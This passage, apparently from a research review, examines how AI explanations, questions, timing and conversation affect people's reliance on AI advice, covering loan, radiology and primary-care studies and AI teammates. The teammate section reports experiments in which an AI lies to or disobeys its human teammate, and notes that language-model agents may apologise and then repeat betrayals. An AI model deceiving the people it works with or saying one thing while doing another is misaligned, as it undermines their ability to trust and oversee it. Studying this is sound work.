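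Forcing had similar results with a language model when Bo and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answer and showed only the argument for it. Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing can make people defer to a machine even more, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings.

### The same content told and asked

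An AI can also phrase its reasons as a question and leave the conclusion to the user. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They asked 204 people to judge whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got the AI's verdict with an explanation, and others got the AI's reasons as a question.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one of the items. The argument was that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended up repealed. An AI could give the same help in two ways (the explanation here is an invented paraphrase):

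- Told: the argument is invalid, because the failure of one bill does not show that every other government action would fail.
- Asked: if one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, does it follow that other government actions can't?

Both versions point to the same flaw. The explanation also gives the verdict, so a reader can accept it without thinking about the argument. The reader has to answer the question to get anything from it. But the question is leading, and few people would answer yes. Neither version helps anyone find out whether the bill was repealed.

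People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want to check other sources.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so when people who were told the answer got items wrong, they must have rejected good advice. The experiment therefore shows that questions can get a correct point across better than statements. It can't show whether questions protect people from an AI that is wrong, and a leading question based on a mistake might mislead people just as well as a statement. Another limitation is that the gain was on flawed arguments. A question that merely made people suspicious would have the same effect on those, but would also make people reject valid arguments.

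Experts may get less from questions than lay people do. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, added questions to a tool that predicts how well treatments for back pain will work. One question was whether it mattered that a patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. Six spine specialists who tried the tool thought such questions wouldn't help them much, because they already considered these facts or found them unimportant. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for beginners.

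The specialists thought a good question should concern something outside their routine, come at the right moment, have an answer they can act on and not demand too much. These views come from six interviews, which did not test how the questions affect specialists' decisions. Fischer and colleagues have since used a language model to write questions to suit each case, but a few of the questions mentioned facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

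Chatbots also ask questions to find out what the user wants before answering. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes these clarifying questions from questions that prompt people to reason. For example, a chatbot that asks which city someone is flying from is collecting information, and its question gives them no reason to doubt its answer.

### Questioning the AI

In a conversation, a user who doubts one part of an explanation can ask about it, which ought to help them understand the AI and rely on it more sensibly. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, using 11 facts about each applicant, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

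One group saw only the prediction. A second could open explanations on a dashboard, including which facts mattered most and what small change to the application would have reversed the prediction. Two more groups got the same explanations in a scripted chat, where they chose questions from buttons. For one of these groups, the script also mentioned the three facts the user had named as reasons for their own decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which picked a suitable explanation and put it into words.

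| What people had besides the prediction | Average time | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 min | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 52 min | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about their own reasons | 45 min | 52% | 26% | 64% |
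| Chat with a language model | 62 min | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people follow the AI more and made them more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. The second effect was strongest among people who chatted with the language model, who kept their own right answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% the AI would have scored alone. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so the figures for keeping a right answer are rough, but the gap between 57% and 11% is very large.

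The tests by He and colleagues don't support their abstract's claim that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The researchers also compared the facts that people named as most important with those that had influenced the AI. By this measure, people who talked to the language model understood the AI significantly worse than any other group that received explanations.

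The results for trust were similar. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the AI more understandable and predictable than people with no explanations, but chatting had no detectable benefit beyond that of the dashboard. The language model's users, who followed wrong predictions the most, tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, though the difference was not significant. The most flexible form of conversation therefore seems to have made both trust and reliance worse.

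He and colleagues blame over-reliance on an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something much better than they do. In their data, people who thought they understood the AI well tended to over-rely on it, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. The researchers also expected that discussing people's own reasons would make them more critical, but it had no detectable effect.

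*Show Me How* (2025) offers weaker evidence for the same concern. It tested a language model that explains what a person would have to change to get a different decision. It reports that novices seemed inclined to over-rely on the model, while people who knew the weaknesses of language models were more cautious, but the researchers did not measure over-reliance directly. Conversation also helps only if people want to ask something, and *Is That Clear?* cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

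### Where the extra effort goes

People who talked to the language model in He's study spent nearly three times as long on the task as people who saw only the prediction, but their decisions were no more accurate. Some of that time was spent waiting for the model, and the researchers required everyone with a chat to view at least two explanations, so extra time is a poor sign that people are checking the advice.

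The timing of the advice affects whether people work on the problem themselves. If the advice is there from the start, they can copy it with almost no effort, and many people in the film experiments evidently did. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the advice makes them work on every case, including the many where the AI is right and they could have skipped the work. A 30-second wait gives them time to think but doesn't make them use it.

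Whether the AI asks a question or holds a conversation affects what people work on. People who are asked a question about a flawed argument go back to the argument, where they can find the flaw themselves. In a conversation about a loan prediction, they examine the AI's reasons, and can learn a lot about those without finding out whether the applicant will repay. If explanations help mainly by making an answer easier to check, discussing the AI's reasons is the wrong focus.

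Effort that seems wasted on one decision may still help with later ones if people learn from it. The 2024 paper *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. These explanations still tell people the answer, but they start from the mistake people are likely to make. According to the paper, the contrastive explanations improved people's own skills more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy.

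Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learned from talking with an AI over a month. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed every item that the AI got wrong in testing, so its advice was good, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the conversations. But by week four, accuracy on the new items people judged alone was 15.3% lower than at the start.

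The decline may be due to tiredness or inattention after the conversations rather than a lost skill, because people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI, did not change significantly. All 67 people used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have declined without it.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people did better on their own afterwards when the chatbot had asked focused questions and taken them through the reasoning step by step, and worse when it had given the answer immediately. However, the chatbot adapted its style to what people wrote rather than being randomly assigned one, so people who were already thinking hard may have prompted it to ask more questions.

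## Clinicians working with AI advice

Most participants in the experiments on explanations, confidence and timing were students or online workers, and many knew too little about the task to check the AI's answer. A radiologist has trained for years for the same task as the AI, so she might be better at accepting good advice and catching bad advice.

Most of the evidence on how clinicians work with AI advice comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases, often with test results and scans. Many describe real patients, but the clinicians' answers don't affect anyone's treatment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used such cases or similar structured tasks, rather than testing support during a consultation.

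### Heat maps that should have given the AI away

In a vignette experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases alone, six with an AI's ratings and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

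Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that were deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the 457 participants also saw a heat map of the X-ray that explained the rating. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

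Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of model.

| AI model | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps did 1.5 points better than those who did not when the model was sound, and 2.2 points better when it was biased. The advantage with biased models should have been much larger if the maps had exposed the bias. Most of the damage from the biased models came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

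Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults in the maps obvious and expected people to notice them. But a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to understand that the map shows what the AI based its rating on, realise that bone density isn't evidence of pneumonia, and disregard the rating. The participants were also younger than average and answering an online survey, so they may have looked less carefully than they would at a patient's X-ray.

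Heat maps have not helped much with sound advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not significant.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations.

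### Faster agreement, right or wrong

In 2022, 220 American doctors read eight chest X-rays with ChestAId, a simulated AI that was right on six and wrong on two. Radiologists made up 132 of the group, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the doctors were still in training. They first looked at each X-ray on their own, then saw ChestAId's diagnosis, a confidence figure and one of two kinds of explanation.

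One group saw a local explanation, which concerns the patient's X-ray. A box marked the part of the image that supported the diagnosis. The other group saw a global explanation, which concerns how the AI works in general. They were shown a typical example of the condition, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

| ChestAId experiment | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
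|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes made doctors significantly more accurate when the AI's advice was right and had no detectable effect on accuracy when it was wrong. The researchers also combined agreement and time into a measure they called simple trust, which is high when a doctor quickly agrees with the AI and strongly negative when a doctor quickly disagrees. Boxes raised simple trust for both right and wrong advice, which the researchers interpreted as reliance without verification.

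Doctors may also have agreed quickly because a box makes advice faster to verify, and this probably explains part of the benefit. Two of the eight cases, a rib fracture and a hiatus hernia, account for about half of the accuracy gap when the AI's advice was correct. For the fracture, 64% of doctors got the diagnosis right when they saw a box and 46% when they saw an example. A box around a small fracture shows a doctor where to look. But if boxes had made checking easier in general, doctors should also have caught more of the AI's errors with them, and there is no sign that they did.

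Doctors with boxes were right on 76% of their readings and doctors with examples on 71%, while ChestAId was right on 75%. Even with the better explanation, then, doctors were only about as accurate as the AI. No group worked without explanations or without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how useful doctors found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking them wouldn't have revealed the difference in accuracy.

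### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a vignette experiment in which 101 American radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

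In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who read an AI model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a brief diagnosis from the model. Neither the brief diagnosis nor a third format significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors.

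Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice only partly support that. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis 30% of the time after reading step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time after reading a brief diagnosis. The reasoning therefore made them no better at rejecting errors than the brief diagnosis did. Radiologists did worse with a list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first item 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

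Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a brief diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. Radiologists accepted about nine in ten right diagnoses, so one more right diagnosis in 20 cases could alone raise their accuracy by as much as 4.5 percentage points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but that test left out many cases.

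### The AI's opinion before or after the doctor's

Doctors may also reason differently if they see the AI's diagnosis before forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared seeing it before and after in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using vignettes and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

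In the AI-first group, each doctor pasted the case into the system, which returned five diagnoses ranked by likelihood and seven next steps. The doctor then wrote an answer and could ask the system to compare their views with its output.

In the AI-second group, the doctor answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then pasted the case and the answer into the AI system. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view. It produced a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor then kept or revised the original answer. Doctors in both groups could go on to discuss the case with the system.

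| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored significantly higher than doctors with ordinary resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The 75% is the average score for the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement could come from reviewing the case a second time. The trial had no group that reviewed the case a second time without AI.

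The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and next steps. This result may not hold with an AI weaker than the doctors. Everett and colleagues didn't report right and wrong advice separately, but they found that after the second opinion, doctors' scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

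The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group, all based on the same two vignettes, and compared the AI's diagnoses with those that doctors in the AI-second group had written. The AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

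This weakens the second opinion in two ways. If the AI lists five diagnoses and three are the doctor's, only two are new. The doctor may also take the overlap as independent confirmation, even though the AI had seen their answer. Nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, but the trial did not test whether the overlap caused that confidence. A system could avoid the problem by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

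Everett and colleagues credit the gains to a design that encourages collaboration, because an earlier trial with the same cases had found little benefit from ordinary ChatGPT. Barney reports in *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses* that 50 doctors in that trial scored 76.3% with ChatGPT and 73.7% without it, while ChatGPT alone scored over 92%. But participants in the new trial also had more experience with generative AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste in the whole case, so they normally saw a full answer from the AI. No group saw that answer without the option of a comparison, so it is unknown how much the comparison itself helped.

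### Results from real clinics

The ChestAId experiment and those by Jabbour, Spitzer, Everett and their colleagues all used vignettes. Much larger studies with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care, use a tool called AI Consult at Penda. GPT-4o reads their notes during the visit and flags possible problems with a diagnosis or treatment, and the officer decides what to change. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician who said that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist.

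*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. All those surveyed said the tool had improved the care they gave.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant. Reviewers who did not know which group they were judging found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group.

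The trial may have been unable to detect a modest benefit to patients, since treatment failed for only about 200 of them in total. A tool that comments on notes may also improve the notes more than the care. A second doctor can check for this by examining the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model.

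*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial in real care, looked for signs that doctors had copied the AI. Some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA, and software did only about as well as chance at telling their notes from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out that doctors followed wrong advice in particular cases, because a note with a mistaken diagnosis may look much like any other.

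The Kenyan trial compared having the AI with not having it, and did not vary the explanation or the order, so its results can't confirm or refute the vignette experiments' findings about either.

### Are professionals better at catching errors?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment that helps to compare professionals with lay people. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table also includes results from Cohen and colleagues' students and from the knee-scan and bowel-lesion studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

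| Who, and on what | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Students, picture puzzles with written reasons | 84% | 16% |
| Students, LSAT questions with written reasons | 89% | 48% |
| Doctors, chest X-rays with boxes | 93% | 24% |
| Doctors, chest X-rays with typical examples | 85% | 26% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 81% | 25% |
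| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82% | 46% |
| Radiologists, knee scans | about 80% | 66% |
| Endoscopists, bowel lesions | about 94% | 42% |

Professionals accepted right advice about as often as the students did. Their error recovery varied widely, and several groups of doctors recovered from the AI's errors less often than the students did on the LSAT. These comparisons are rough, because the tasks differed in how plausible the AI's errors were and how many answers were possible. The knee-scan and bowel-lesion readers had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have helped them stick with it when it was right.

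The mammogram experiment gives a fairer test of expertise, since everyone read the same images. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though still less than half the time. Both groups agreed with correct suggestions almost equally often, so experience seems to help people tell good advice from bad rather than just making them more sceptical.

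Pathologists also gave an AI's advice a lot of weight when their answer was a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, a weight of advice of 0.51. Earlier research usually found weights of 0.2 to 0.3, though much of it used human advisers. The pathologists moved towards the AI's number whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, and this effect appeared to be stronger under time pressure.

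## An AI teammate that explains its own actions

An AI teammate may act as well as give advice, unlike an AI that reads X-rays, which offers an opinion and leaves the doctor to act on it. The teammate might search part of a building, cook half the orders or help write an article, and sometimes it does something its partner did not want. If it then explains what it did, the partner wants to learn whether the AI had a good reason and whether they can count on it next time.

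Accounts like this are often hard to check. A person who doubts a highlighted route through a maze can trace the line, but a firefighter whose robot reports that it was busy in another room may have only the report to go on.

### Explaining disobedience and explaining a lie

*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 156 people responded to scenarios about a human or AI teammate. The teammate disobeyed a human's order in some scenarios and lied in others. The researchers compared reactions to teammates that did and did not explain their actions. Participants rated how much they trusted the teammate and how effective they thought the team was.

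Trust in the AI rose when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but fell when it explained why it had lied. This is likely because people can interpret disobedience in several ways. The AI may have broken down, misunderstood, or known something the human did not, and an explanation can point to the last of these. An explanation for a lie confirms that the AI deceived its teammate on purpose. People also have less reason to believe that explanation, because the AI has just proved unreliable.

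*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of mistakes with explanations of deliberate decisions. On a simulated military mission, a virtual human or a robot led the way and warned the participant of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The researchers measured three aspects of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence (concern for the participant's welfare) and integrity (keeping to principles the participant accepts). Explaining a mistake repaired trust in all three, while explaining a choice repaired only trust in the partner's ability. The results did not differ between the virtual human and the robot.

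This fits the finding that explaining a lie does not help, since a lie is a choice. But disobeying an order can also be a choice, and explaining that did help. Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether people agree with the priorities it reveals. The robot that took the fast route had put the mission ahead of its partner's safety, and saying so makes it look competent but not caring. Zhang and colleagues also found that people's ethical outlook affected how they saw the AI teammate, as we would expect if they were judging its reasons as well as its skill.

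People seem to approve of a robot's disobedience when it prevents harm. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked 55 volunteers from two US Navy centres to compare two imaginary warehouse robots. Both robots carried out a harmless order. Then a worker told each one to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One replied "Okay" and did it, while the other refused and cited the safety rules. The robot that refused scored 3.75 for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 5, and the obedient one scored 2.84. The volunteers also said they would be more willing to rely on the robot that refused (4.38 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale), but they wanted a way to monitor its decisions as much as they did for the obedient robot.

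The robot always gave a reason when it refused, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the refusal. The reason probably mattered, since the largest gain on one of the trust questionnaires was for "provides appropriate information". The refusal was also plainly correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that a robot that sometimes refuses harmless orders might lose more trust than one that always obeys, and they are testing this.

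Zhang et al. and Briggs and Wasylyshyn collected only ratings of imagined events. Nobody depended on the AI, so neither experiment can show whether an explanation changes what people do or how well a team performs.

### A refusal in the middle of a game

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants spent about 20 minutes putting out fires in a computer game with a robot teammate that followed a programmed route. Some fires took both of them to put out. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when the player called. It was helping someone leave the building, but the player could not see this. Half the participants got the message "I'm busy", and the other half were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

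| Average trust in the robot, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but people who received one had almost fully regained their trust by the end. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason for it. The robot's return may also have helped. The explanation implied that the robot would help once the evacuation was over, and it did, so players had some evidence that the explanation was true. Players who were told "I'm busy" had no such claim to check. That reply is also rather rude, and the experiment did not include a polite refusal without a reason, so rudeness may account for some of the difference.

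A longer trust questionnaire, which participants filled in before and after the game, gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Average scores fell by 6.35 points when the robot gave no reason and by 5.79 when it gave one. The researchers emphasise that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The results concern trust, not how well the teams fought fires. Players also had to call the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not, so trust could have little effect on how much they relied on it.

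The robot later behaved the same way in both groups because the researchers had programmed it to. A language-model agent, by contrast, can apologise convincingly and then repeat what it apologised for. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines how apologies and offers of compensation relate to the next moves of agents that can cooperate with or betray each other. If what agents say often doesn't match what they do, an explanation that restores trust could lead people to rely on an agent more than its behaviour justifies.

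### When a team needs to know

A teammate has something to explain after a surprising refusal, but most of what it does is routine. A 2024 experiment varied how much an AI teammate explained and how much autonomy it had, and participants judged the one that explained less to be more trustworthy and more competent. The researchers interpreted this to mean that teams want explanations only when they need to know something.

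That is plausible, because a colleague who explains every step takes up attention and can seem unsure of the job. But it is an interpretation of people's judgements, and a quiet AI that people consider competent may still be making mistakes that an explanation would have revealed.

Explanations can also affect how well people do the work. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja and colleagues (2021) found that explanations helped novices understand better what was going on but required extra mental effort. Experts performed worse with explanations. The researchers concluded that, for experts, the burden of paying attention to the explanations outweighed the benefit of the additional information.

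People may care less about why an AI teammate did something than about what is happening now. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* reports a survey about hypothetical teams in which the AI shared different kinds of information. Helping the team keep track of the situation and remember things had the strongest effect on people's attitudes and on how well they thought the team would think together. Information that explained the AI had less effect. Much of the benefit depended on whether people felt positively about the AI as a teammate. The evidence is only suggestive because people were again reacting to imagined teams.

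### A robot that reports how far it trusts its partner

A teammate can also explain what it thinks of the person it works with. An AI that shares out tasks needs some estimate of what its partner can and will do, and its decisions may seem arbitrary if it keeps the estimate to itself. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, built a rescue robot that kept such an estimate for three tasks: searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. For each task it calculated

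trust in the person = belief that they can do it + belief that they will do it

Both beliefs started at zero and rose or fell by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on what the person did. For example, lying about where a critically injured victim was lowered both by 0.4. The robot also took into account that people tend to prefer easier tasks. If its trust in the person was low and it had seen enough consistent behaviour, it might clear an obstacle alone instead of waiting for help.

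The researchers recruited 120 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, through their own networks. Each played a ten-minute search-and-rescue game with a robot. In the basic version, the robot reported only practical information, such as which area it was searching. In five other versions, it also showed how much it trusted the player, in words or graphics, with or without reasons, and either continuously or in occasional summaries.

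| What the robot showed about its trust | Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| Short messages with reasons, continuously | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| Charts with reasons, continuously | 4.24 | 4.31 |
| Written summaries with reasons, occasionally | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Charts with reasons, occasionally | 4.10 | 4.28 |
| Coloured bars without reasons, continuously | no significant gain | no significant gain |

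Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that explaining the robot's trust improves people's trust and satisfaction, while merely displaying it does not. The evidence that displaying it doesn't help is weak, because the bars did not differ significantly from either the basic version or the four versions with reasons. The experiment also cannot show whether words work better than graphics, or continuous updates better than summaries. Five students each built one version for a degree project, and the researchers acknowledge that the versions differed in many other ways.

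The robot's trust in people also stayed high in every version, so its reports were mostly positive. For example, a player who announced which area they would search might read that the robot's trust in them had increased. Some of the players' added trust in the robot may simply be a response to praise. This experiment provides little evidence on the harder question of how people react to a robot that explains why it *distrusts* them.

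People who trusted the robot more did not comply with it more. The share of its suggested tasks that they took on did not differ significantly between versions. However, the robot's estimate of their competence rose from 0.66 to about 0.8 in three of the five versions, including the one that showed bars without reasons. Centeio Jorge and colleagues see this as a sign that people performed better, but they also suggest that players may have used the reports to decide how to behave. A player who sees what raises the estimate can do more of it without saving more victims, and the researchers did not report how many victims the teams saved.

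### One-way and two-way messages in a shared kitchen

The rescue robot's partner could not see the whole map, but messages may add less when teammates can see nearly everything each other does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* with a game based on *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI agent make burgers to order in real time. They work in a small kitchen, share a narrow passage and can see each other's every move. GPT-4o mini, a small language model of the time, helped direct the agent and wrote its messages of up to ten words. People sent messages by clicking buttons, for example to say that the team needed bread.

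The experiment had 68 participants in four groups. Both the person and the agent could send messages in the first group, only the person could in the second, only the agent could in the third, and neither could in the fourth. Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the agent. One version had a theory of mind module, software that inferred the person's habits and plans from their actions and adjusted the agent's behaviour to match. The table shows the average of each team's best score.

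| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Teams without messages scored highest and teams with two-way messages scored lowest. The gap was about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. The researchers report that communication had a significant effect on performance. Teams with two-way messages also had more failures, such as missed orders and kitchen fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

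Participants said that sending messages added to their workload and that the agent's messages were hard to follow while cooking. But most people who could send messages sent fewer than one on average, so the time spent sending them can't explain much of the 15-point gap. In the group where only the person could send messages, people received nothing from the agent and sent it almost nothing. Their games were practically the same as games without messages, yet they scored about seven points lower. With only 16 to 18 people in each group, a difference that size can easily arise by chance, so the 15-point gap may also be partly chance. Distraction from the agent's messages could still reasonably explain some of it.

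People felt that the agent with the theory of mind module understood them better, although nobody had told them what distinguished the two versions. The module did not significantly change team scores, though in an earlier test with a simple computer-controlled partner it had raised the average from 115.5 to 136. A design that helps one AI work with another may therefore not help it work with people. The main findings on perception are about whether people felt understood, and do not show whether they trusted the agent more.

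Participants explained how they made sense of the agent mostly by describing what it did. They felt it understood them when it picked up tasks they had left, and some noticed that its messages did not match its actions. Those who did read the messages said they helped to avoid duplicate work. A more capable model would presumably match its words to its actions better, but people would still have to read the messages while cooking under time pressure. Slower work, such as writing advertisements together, leaves more time for messages.

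### Leaving something out and being vague

Writing together depends much more on what partners tell each other. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence*, studied what happens when those messages are poor. The 126 participants planned columns for a popular astronomy account on the Chinese platform WeChat and wrote a 500-word article with a partner. Some were paired with DeepSeek, a language model whose replies the researchers had largely scripted, and others with a person working for the researchers.

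The partner caused two kinds of misunderstanding. Sometimes it left out information, for example by responding to only part of a plan. At other times it gave ambiguous replies, such as "This option still needs consideration". Chen and Zhang expected omissions to do less harm, because people can notice that something is missing and ask for it, but may carry on without noticing that they have misunderstood an ambiguous reply.

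Their results mostly agree. Ambiguity was associated with lower trust, poorer communication and lower marks from three expert judges. The effect on trust was small (a standardised difference of 0.22), and the effect on performance was somewhat larger (0.37) but only just significant. Ambiguity seemed to damage trust and communication slightly more when the partner was an AI, but its effect on performance did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. According to the paper's abstract, omissions by the AI significantly reduce trust, but in the analysis and conclusion ambiguity is the greater problem.

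The design makes even these results doubtful. According to the paper, every participant experienced both kinds of misunderstanding and rated their trust once, after the task. A single rating cannot show how much trust a person lost through omissions and how much through ambiguity. Elsewhere the paper says the researchers assigned participants to four separate groups, which would make the comparison possible but contradicts the rest of the description.

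Chen and Zhang also argue that losing trust made teams perform worse. People who trusted their partner more communicated and performed better, but they rated their trust after finishing the work. Someone who struggled through an article with a vague partner may trust that partner less because the work went badly.

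## An AI agent in a shared workspace: the advertising experiment

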